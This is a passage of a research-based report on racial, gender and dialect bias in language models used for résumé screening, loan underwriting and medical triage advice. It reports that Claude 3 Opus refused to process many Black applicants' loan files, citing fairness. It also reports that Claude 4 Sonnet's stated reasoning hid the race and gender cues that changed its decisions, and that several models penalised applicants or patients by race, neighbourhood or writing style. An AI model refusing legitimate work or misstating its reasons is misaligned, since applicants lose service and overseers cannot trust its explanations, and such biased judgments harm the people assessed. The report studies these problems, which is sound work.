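Tests with names have a longer history, and their results have changed. In 2024, University of Washington researchers reported that three models favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time when ranking résumés, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These were embedding models, which compare texts by similarity instead of answering questions.

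Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 chat models screen applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name and answered *yes* or *no* to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted just the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black-named one in 443, so the gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Here are the gaps for some of the models, with positive numbers meaning an advantage for white names or for men.

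| Model | Release | Accepted (%) | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
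| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The acceptance rates are from the race test. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, two did so weakly, and four showed no detectable difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations, but the older generation consists of one model. The absence of a penalty for Black names in 13 models from eight developers is therefore much better established than a change from the older generation.

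Small gaps in acceptance rates can be large relative differences in rejection rates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of applicants, so a gap of 2.12 points means it rejected about 10 percent of those with Black names and 8 percent of those with white names. A Black name therefore raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter.

Larger gaps appear when the prompt looks more like one from a real company. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with changed names and instructions not to discriminate. In a plain prompt, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. When the researchers added the company's name and location and a description of its culture, Mistral Small selected Black candidates for interviews 11 percentage points more often than white ones, up from 2. With similar additions, GPT-4o,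 Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women.

The gap remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted the companies' own statements about diversity, so those statements alone don't explain it. The instructions against discrimination may explain part of the gap, since a model could overreact to them, but not all of it, because Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction without such instructions.

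Asking the model for its reasons didn't expose the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning contained only ordinary remarks about qualifications and never mentioned race or gender.

The results also depend on what a model is asked to produce. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini invited women to interviews slightly more often than men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that the same model estimated salaries averaging $899 higher for men with the same work history. The men's résumés also used words like *decisive* where the women's used words like *empathetic*. In a follow-up test of four models, the masculine wording alone raised the estimates in all four, and a masculine name, title and pronouns alone raised them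 in three of the four when the models acted as ordinary recruiters. A model can thus invite women to interviews more often and still suggest paying them less. Differences by race were less consistent from model to model.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in job applications, loan applications and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the choice between rating and ranking applicants mattered about as much as the names did. However, Keita and colleagues cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model scored Black men lower. Overall, name bias in newer models is usually small and often favours Black applicants, but an employer can't assume that either is true of a particular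 model and task.

### Why a college can help and a dialect can hurt

Törnberg suggests, much as Hofmann and colleagues do, that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to find. Testing for name bias only requires replacing Emily with Lakisha and checking whether the score drops, while testing for dialect bias requires matched texts and some knowledge of AAE. But he did not compare models before and after the training that supposedly made the correction, so his explanation remains speculative.

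An experiment by Karvonen and Marks shows that models don't automatically penalise Black applicants whenever the cue to race is indirect. They replaced the names on résumés with membership in a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) and two with mostly white students (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges.

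The status of a racial cue may matter more than its visibility. A degree from Howard is an achievement, and training data contains a great deal of praise for such colleges, but also a great deal of contempt for AAE. If so, the training that makes models favour Black names also makes them favour applicants from Black colleges, but when the cue is dialect, a stronger bias against the language itself outweighs that effect.

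The same researchers devised an edit to a model's internal state that could test this. They found the direction that separates texts about Black and white people, then moved every state to the midpoint along it, so that the model could no longer easily use the difference. The edit kept racial gaps below 2.5 points, and it also worked for the colleges, although the researchers had derived it from names and explicit statements of race. Someone could apply it while a model judges Törnberg's introductions. If the penalty for AAE disappeared, the model was probably reacting to race, and if it stayed, the model was reacting to the language or its low prestige. The penalty might also grow, because the edit would remove any advantage the model had been giving Black applicants.

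### Interviews and accents

A spoken interview can put AAE speakers at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the transcript may be wrong. Axios reports that the leading speech-to-text systems get Black people's words wrong much more often than white people's. If the transcript garbles a good answer, a model that scores keywords or clarity will mark it down even if the model isn't biased against AAE. Second, the model may mark down AAE grammar, which appears even in a perfect transcript. Transcripts don't record accent, so in a system that reads them, accent can affect the score only by causing transcription errors.

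Newer models can process recordings directly, so their answers can depend on the voice itself. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on recordings of 24 people with different first languages. The answers varied least with accent when the models reviewed job candidates (1.97 on the paper's measure) and most when they gave advice (8.25). This is mildly reassuring about hiring, at least for foreign accents.

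*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared answers to speakers with six English accents and found no significant effect of accent when it pooled the models, but this hid differences between them. LFM2-Audio's answers were 0.59 points more helpful to speakers with a Southern British accent than to those with an Eastern European one, while the largest difference between accents for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. The tone stayed polite throughout, and 88 percent of the comparisons of respectfulness were ties, so an applicant could have received a less helpful answer without any rudeness.

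Neither experiment tested AAE, so they don't show whether these models would penalise it in an interview. Accents do affect how people judge job candidates. In ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, 153 listeners in Australia rated the employability of 30 voices. They rated Anglo women highest, above Anglo men, and women with non-Anglo accents lowest. The effect of accent evidently depends on sex, so a test of a speech model should include men and women with each accent and report their results separately.

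### From recommendations to rejections

Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to prevent biased hiring, though employers often cite it as a safeguard against biased software. In the University of Washington study, 528 people chose between job candidates. They showed little racial bias without recommendations, but when they received deliberately biased recommendations from a simulated AI system, their choices followed those recommendations. The candidates were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the study did not test dialect. Reviewers might be even less likely to notice dialect bias, because a low score for "communication" sounds like a legitimate reason to reject a candidate.

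An audit can also miss a disparity in a hiring tool that is already in use. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a platform that assesses job applicants. About 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits, which pooled all positions, had found no significant racial disparities.

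In a made-up example, a hiring tool accepts 80 percent of white and 70 percent of Asian applicants for one job, and 40 and 30 percent for another. White applicants apply equally to both jobs, while three quarters of Asian applicants apply to the first. Overall, the tool accepts 60 percent of each group, even though it accepts a smaller share of Asian applicants for each job. An audit of dialect could miss a disparity in the same way if AAE speakers apply to different jobs from SAE speakers.

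Dialect bias would also be hard to audit because employers may record applicants' race but have no reason to record how they speak. If a tool favoured Black applicants who write SAE and rejected those who write AAE, its overall results for Black applicants could look fair.

Legal claims have also focused on groups so far. As Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

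### Has the bias moved from names to dialect?

Hiring doesn't yet show a capability-harm divergence, because none of these studies measured how well successive models pick good employees. The evidence on names also counts against a divergence, since the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested don't share GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white applicants. Törnberg's tests of 19 models show that the dialect penalty is still widespread in 2026, but he did not run the same texts on older models. The evidence that dialect bias grows with model size comes from tasks other than hiring.

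Language models were probably biased against both names and dialects from the start, and developers dealt only with the bias against names. Hofmann and colleagues found strong covert bias against dialect speakers in GPT3.5 and in earlier models. Nobody has shown that this bias grew as bias against names shrank.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by repeating the résumé audit with a short written answer added to each profile, in AAE for half of the applicants and in SAE for the other half, under both Black and white names. Running the experiment on models from GPT-3.5-turbo onwards would show whether the penalty for dialect rose, fell or stayed the same while the penalty for names disappeared. It would also show whether models penalize white applicants as much as Black ones for writing *he workin'*. Until employers run tests like this, the name audits are very poor evidence of how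 a model will treat applicants who answer its questions, although they are good evidence of how it treats names.

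## Credit scoring and lending

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether a lending decision changes when the applicant writes in AAE. The question doesn't apply to most credit scores, because they aren't based on anything the applicant writes. A credit score predicts whether someone will default (fail to repay) from records such as missed payments, debts, the number of accounts and recent applications for credit. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) built their own scoring models from up to 219 such variables and got results similar to those of a widely used commercial score.

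Dialect can still reach a lender through free text in an application, a customer's message explaining a late payment, or a language model that decides whether to lend and on what terms. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 38 percent of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. That figure includes lenders whose software only sorts documents, so it doesn't show how many let a model judge an applicant's own words.

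Lending is nevertheless a good place to look for a capability-harm divergence, because lenders eventually learn which of their borrowers repaid.

### How a more accurate model can widen a gap

Suppose 2,000 people with the same income and debts apply for a loan, half from group A and half from group B. A simple model uses only income and debts, so it estimates a 10 percent risk of default for everyone, which is the true average. A more flexible model also finds a pattern in past payments and correctly separates people with a 5 percent risk from people with a 15 percent risk. Group A has 700 people with the lower risk, but group B has only 300. The lender approves anyone with an estimated risk of 10 percent or less.

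| | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 1,000 | 700 |
| Approved in group B | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share of borrowers who default (%) | 10 | 5 |
| Refused in group A but would have repaid | 0 | 255 |
| Refused in group B but would have repaid | 0 | 595 |

Neither model uses group membership. The flexible model halves the default rate, but group B now gets fewer than half as many loans as group A. This is a capability-harm divergence if the harm is the number of people refused a loan they would have repaid, but not if the harm is overestimating a group's risk. The simple model underestimated group B's risk, which averaged 12 percent, and overestimated group A's, which averaged 8 percent.

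*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine learning models for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. Machine learning predicted default better, but in a simulated credit market it widened the gaps in interest rates both between and within groups.

A flexible model could widen the gaps in two ways. It can find real relationships that a simple model misses, as in the example. It can also triangulate, reconstructing a characteristic it isn't allowed to use, such as race, from a combination of other variables. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gaps mainly to the first mechanism. Their result is the clearest sign of a capability-harm divergence in lending, although it comes from a simulation and not from what lenders charged after changing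 their models.

Later findings are mixed. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports that machine learning improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority consumers, because it handled short or damaged credit histories better. This is consistent with Fuster and colleagues, since lenders can use a model that is more accurate for a group and still charge many of its members more. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting to smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in loan costs. However, automated underwriting isn't necessarily more accurate, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of accuracy.

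Approval rates can differ between groups even when the lending decision is unbiased. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that recorded risk factors such as credit scores explain most of the racial gap in mortgage denials. Unrecorded risk factors explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. But if credit scores are less accurate for some groups, adjusting for them can hide a problem.

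### An error in borrowers' favour

Ordinary scoring models can also err in a disadvantaged group's favour. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 personal loans from a US online lender that approved and priced loans without human involvement. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. The annual return was 7.7 percent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers received relatively cheap loans for their risk. Women received relatively expensive ones, with a return of 9.1 percent compared with 8.3 percent for men.

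The lender's pricing policy can't explain the lower return on loans to Black borrowers, because the lender wanted higher returns on riskier loans and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups. Coots and colleagues trace the lower return to the risk model. The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables, without race or gender. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women.

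Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but US law forbids it, and the correction would make loans more expensive for Black borrowers. The profit test also covers only people who got a loan, so it can't show whether the lender wrongly refused others.

### Thin files and noisy scores

A model can be right about a group on average and still rank its members poorly by risk. Blattner and Nelson tested this on credit records covering 50 million people, using the area under the curve (AUC) to measure accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC of a widely used score was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

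Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. This measure is imperfect, but it allows a score to be tested on rejected applicants as well as approved ones.

A noisy score hurts good applicants because a sensible lender relies on it less. In a simple version of the lender's calculation,

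estimated risk = w × (risk suggested by the file) + (1 − w) × (average risk of similar applicants)

where *w* is larger when the file is more informative. Suppose the average risk is 12 percent, the lender's limit is 8 percent, and two applicants' files both suggest a risk of 4 percent. With a long credit history and a *w* of 0.8, the estimate is 5.6 percent and the lender approves. With a thin file and a *w* of 0.4, it is 8.8 percent and the lender refuses. The second applicant may be just as reliable but has no way to prove it.

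Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave minority applicants more weight in training, but neither step meaningfully reduced this gap in accuracy. Differences in credit files, such as few loans, a short history or a past default, explained about half of it. *Credit Scores* gives a more optimistic account of what machine learning can do with poor data. Both could be right, since predictions can improve most for minority consumers and remain less accurate than for other people.

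Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had refused even though the loan was worth making. The problem also perpetuates itself, because someone who can't get a loan can't build the credit record needed for the next one.

### Language models as underwriters

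Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked language models to underwrite 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They created six versions of each application, pairing a race label (*Black* or *White*) with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The model had to approve or deny the loan and choose an interest rate between 3 and 10 percent.

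GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher for them. To get the same approval rate, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher. The gaps were larger for riskier applicants, reaching 13.3 points in approvals and 0.47 points in interest at a credit score of 654. That extra interest would cost a borrower about $35,700 over 30 years on an average loan.

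All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval decisions varied much more between models. The smaller Llama 3 approved every application, so its approval rates could not differ by race. Claude 3 Opus approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often, and it gave a usable answer for only 74 percent of them, compared with nearly all white applicants. The reason given in its refusals was that race should not influence lending, but refusing to process an application because it identifies the applicant as Black may not help that applicant much.

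Bowen and colleagues note that Opus had a larger approval gap than Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model, and conclude that better models won't necessarily be fairer. The warning is reasonable, but this pair is weak evidence of a trend because Sonnet approved 97 percent of all applications, which left little room for a gap.

These results also complicate the contrast between overt and covert bias. GPT3.5 and GPT4 produced mostly flattering adjectives for Black people in the tests by Hofmann and colleagues, yet GPT-4 Turbo penalised loan applicants labelled as Black, so favourable descriptions of a group do not guarantee fair decisions about it. When names replaced the label, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest. When only the city varied, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not significant. The overt cue therefore had the largest effect in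 this task.

### Newer models and weaker cues

Tests of newer models have used names and neighbourhoods. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no significant name bias in lending or hiring. Their lending test gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 consumer credit files under 40 different names. The models rated the applicants, approved or denied them, and ranked them in groups of four.

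The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test interest rates, where all eight older models had shown a gap. Its ranking test in lending was also too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one earlier work had found in charitable aid. Vohra and Ravikiran themselves caution that results for names may not carry over to dialect.

Agarwal and colleagues found large gaps in how often smaller models denied mortgage applications from minority and white neighbourhoods. They took real applications from mostly minority neighbourhoods, all of which lenders had denied in 2023, and made 8,373 pairs. One version in each pair kept the original neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, and the other used the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly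 more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the original applications and 34.0 percent of the versions with a white neighbourhood's figures.

Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but the reasons it gave for denials differed. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the white-neighbourhood versions. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, and an applicant can't correct or dispute "Other". Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model specialised for finance, cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

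The missing credit information may have inflated the gaps, because the models had little other information to use. The prompt also referred to race fairly openly by giving the neighbourhood's minority percentage, whereas a landlord who hears an accent or a model that reads *he be workin'* would have to infer race from the dialect.

### Asking the model to be unbiased

Bowen and colleagues added the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" to each question. With GPT-4 Turbo, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the interest rate gap.

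Agarwal and colleagues had much less success. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, under two of their instructions.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A third instruction, to be fair and obey the law, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. It also made Qwen cite "Other" more often for minority neighbourhoods in every state and group tested. A lender who looked only for specific complaints about these applicants might have thought the instruction had worked.

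The models in this study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers used a prompt format that three of them weren't trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also had an easier task, since it could disregard a line labeled *Race*. A dialect is harder to disregard while reading a message written in it, and a similar instruction that Kondapally and colleagues tried on tweets had small and inconsistent effects.

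### Bad records and bad associations

A credit scoring model and a language model can disadvantage the same person for different reasons. The scoring model learns from whether people repaid their loans, so a lender can compare its predictions with the outcomes and find the errors. Longer and more complete records would make it more accurate for people with little credit history. The language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested learned from text to associate AAE with laziness, without repayment records that could correct the association.

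A language model can have such associations and still predict risk well. In slides from January 2026 with the same title as their paper, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) compare GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates with the outcomes of 1,000 real loans. The suggested rates predicted which borrowers fell behind. After adjustment for credit score, debt and loan size, the real lenders did not charge Black borrowers significantly more. The model did not suggest significantly higher rates for Black borrowers when the prompt left out race, but it added about 0.43 percentage points to their rates when the prompt included it.

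Bowen and colleagues argue that this surcharge makes no business sense, because Black and white borrowers fell behind at similar rates. The sample is too small to be sure of this, since the estimated difference of 1.1 percentage points had a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The stronger evidence is that the model treated identical files differently.

Removing race from the file worked here, but a lender can't remove dialect from a message without rewriting it. Training the model on repayment data might not help either. If AAE speakers have less in savings on average, partly because of past discrimination, and the lender's data doesn't include savings, dialect would help to predict default. A more accurate model would use it, triangulating from language instead of numbers, and would penalize every AAE speaker who does have savings.

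To distinguish this from prejudice, researchers could add a short explanation of a missed payment, in AAE or SAE, to each of the 1,000 applications and run them through the model with and without details of the applicant's savings. If the penalty for AAE disappeared when the savings were included, that would suggest the model had used dialect to guess at finances, whereas a penalty that remained would look more like prejudice.

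### What US law covers

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact. NCLC (2026), a consumer law organisation, says disparate-impact liability covers practices that are neutral on their face but adversely affect people in a protected group. Coots and colleagues explain that a borrower must first identify a practice that causes a significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. Dialect bias in a model would usually be disparate impact, since the lender would not have intended it.

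On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit. The rule takes effect on July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulation has stated that the act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, but not car loans or credit cards, and the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

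In hiring, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue, as they have in the Workday case. For triage, a 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through software used to support decisions about patients. It also requires hospitals to look for tools whose inputs measure race, among other characteristics. A model that reacts to dialect has no such input, so a hospital could easily overlook it.

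None of these laws lists dialect as a protected characteristic. Federal hiring guidelines do treat the "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group as part of national origin, but this helps people with foreign accents more obviously than AAE speakers. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that an employer's ban on dreadlocks was not racial discrimination under Title VII, because the law protects traits people can't change, not cultural practices. An employer could make the same argument about AAE. The argument is weaker against a disparate-impact claim, because the applicant only has to prove that penalising dialect disproportionately excludes Black applicants, not that dialect is equivalent to race. An employer that used dialect in order to screen out Black applicants would be discriminating intentionally.

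### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and imposes duties on providers of such systems before anyone sues. These include checking training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties.

| Applies from | Systems covered | Examples |
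|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Uses that the act itself lists as high-risk | Assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, triage of emergency patients |
| August 2, 2028 | AI in products that already need outside safety checks under other EU laws | Many medical devices |

Software that only detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category. Either date could apply to a triage tool, depending on whether it is high-risk because of its use or because it is a medical device.

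The duty to check for bias depends on what counts as unlawful discrimination, and EU law on race and ethnic origin protects some dialect speakers more clearly than others. A Black applicant whom a model rejects for writing in a variety associated with Black speakers has a plausible claim. A Bavarian whom a model rates as uneducated would find it much harder to argue that Bavarian is an ethnic origin, even though Bui and colleagues found that every model they tested was biased against German dialect writers.

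## Medical triage and advice

Dialect can affect medical decisions more directly than lending decisions, because patients often describe their symptoms in their own words. Researchers have tested how a model's advice changes with a patient's writing style and stated race, but there are very few clinical tests of dialect. The most direct one measures how well a system finds the answer to a health question. No published test seems to compare a model's triage advice for the same symptoms described in AAE and in SAE.

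### Where models read patients' words

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* uses three levels. Emergent cases immediately need an ambulance, an emergency department or a doctor, non-emergent cases can wait for an appointment, and self-care means staying at home or going to a pharmacy. Under-triage leaves a seriously ill person waiting, while over-triage sends people to hospital unnecessarily. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) treats under-triage of urgent cases as typically the worse mistake.

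Many clinics let patients write to them through an online portal. BlackDoctor's *How Patient Portal Communication May Contribute to Health Disparities for Black Patients* explains that these messages may go to a pool of staff, who decide how to handle them, rather than straight to the doctor. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) note in *The Medium is the Message* that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, uses the language model GPT-4 to assist with messages to patients and with clinical notes. People who type their symptoms into a symptom checker or chatbot get advice that no clinician has reviewed.

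Speech reaches a model through AI scribes, which record a visit, transcribe it and draft the doctor's note. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, several transcripts may fit the same sounds, especially when speech is fast or accented, and the software may attribute a doctor's question to the patient. "Any chest pain?" could then end up in the record as a symptom. A scribe's note will usually be in standard English, so a second model that uses the note as input won't receive the patient's dialect, though any errors in the note will remain. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most published evaluations of scribes have covered English-speaking patients in simple visits.

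### Changing the style of a message

Gourabathina and colleagues tested whether a model's advice depends on how a patient writes. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They made nine altered versions of each text while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Five changes were mechanical: typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all capitals and all lower case. The other four swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the tone more hesitant, or made it more dramatic ("colourful").

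Four models then advised the patients: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med. The researchers recorded whether the models told patients to manage at home, to come in for a visit, and to use a resource such as a lab test or a referral. Models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same, so the researchers also ran the original messages again and subtracted that background rate of change. The table shows the remaining change in percentage points, averaged over the models.

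| Alteration | Any change in home-care advice | Newly told to manage at home | Wrongly told to manage at home | No longer told to visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Hesitant tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

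The "wrongly" column includes only cases with a clinician's answer to compare against, which were 80 percent of the cancer cases and 60 percent of the Reddit posts. Among those, the colourful tone led the models to send home about 6 more patients per 100 who needed care. Advice about tests and referrals changed less.

The models' overall accuracy did not fall, so they must have made fewer mistakes of the opposite kind. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would miss the change, even though sending ill people home is the more dangerous mistake.

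The results for tone are less certain than those for the mechanical changes. Llama-3-8B, the smallest Llama in the test, generated the tone rewrites and extracted the advice from all the models' answers. The colourful messages were 10 to 15 percent longer than the originals, so the rewriting may have changed more than the tone.

None of the nine alterations is a dialect. Typing errors and missing capital letters follow no rule that a model could associate with a group of speakers. Gourabathina and colleagues use typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, a crude imitation of how such patients write. Their results show that these models' advice depends on features of writing unrelated to the illness. This makes an effect of dialect more plausible, but its size and direction can't be predicted from these results.

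One result does resemble covert bias. The researchers removed the gender markers from the cases and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The models' advice differed between patients they guessed were women and those they guessed were men. A model can evidently infer something about who is writing and give advice that varies with it, although the guesses may also reflect differences in the patients' complaints.

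### Clinical tests of dialect

The most direct test with AAE concerns search rather than advice. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, using a retriever, a program that ranks documents by how well they match the question. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested six retrievers on health questions in AAE and SAE. The retrievers searched 112,165 replies from doctors on an online health service, and the correct result for each question was the reply the patient originally received.

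The researchers scored each question by the reciprocal of the correct reply's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. They ran two versions of the test. In the paired version, they compared 4,999 SAE questions with copies to which software had added AAE features. In the other, they compared 647 real questions that a classifier had labelled as AAE with 659 real SAE questions. They calculated the gap in each version as the average SAE score minus the average AAE score.

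| Retriever | Paired questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| BM25 (matches words only) | 0.024 | 0.040 |

Every retriever ranked the correct reply lower for AAE in both tests, and the gap was statistically significant in every case except BGE on the real questions. A gap of 0.05 would result if the correct reply dropped from first to second place in one question out of ten. That may not affect a chatbot that reads the top ten documents, but it could affect one that reads only the first.

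Both sets of questions have flaws. The software produced sentences that few people would write, such as *Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored*. The real questions avoid this problem, but they differ in subject as well as dialect. Words such as *she*, *periods* and *baby* were more typical of the AAE set, so some of the gap may come from women's health questions being harder to match. Tang and colleagues write that the gap tends to be about 1.7 times larger on real questions for all retrievers. That is true of the average, but BGE's gap was smaller. The two tests agree, which is good evidence that AAE speakers get somewhat worse search results. The study did not test whether they also get worse advice.

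About 120 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, but training data contains little of it. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) cites research using ChrF++, a score for how closely a model's text matches a reference text. Models scored between 76.3 and 83.4 on the Pidgin used by the BBC, but only about 54 on the Pidgin used in everyday communities. The paper argues that a model's clinical reasoning becomes guesswork when patients write in a variety it has rarely seen. That is plausible, but these language scores don't measure how often models get a diagnosis wrong.

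*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used people's real writing but did not isolate a dialect. The researchers took conversations that 1,396 people had had with chatbots and added the same medical question to the end of each. A doctor had checked that the right answer did not depend on who was asking. On a little under half of the questions, Llama 3's probability of answering *yes* differed significantly between Black and white users. Such a shift may not change the answer, and the researchers had chosen questions on which the model was unsure.

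Both models in that study were more likely to tell Black users than white users to seek medical help. This difference is not evidence about AAE, because most of the Black users came from Africa. Some users may also have mentioned their background, and people from different places may have discussed different subjects.

*Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication* (Lee, Chang and Yang, 2025) studied whether GPT-4 and Llama could play AAE-speaking patients, partly to train doctors. Models often get the frequency of AAE features wrong, so doctors might learn a caricature unless AAE speakers check the scripts.

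A proper test of triage would not be hard to build from this work. AAE speakers could rewrite the Reddit posts that Gourabathina and colleagues used, and other AAE speakers could check that the symptoms were unchanged. A casual SAE version of each post would help separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

### When the model is told who the patient is

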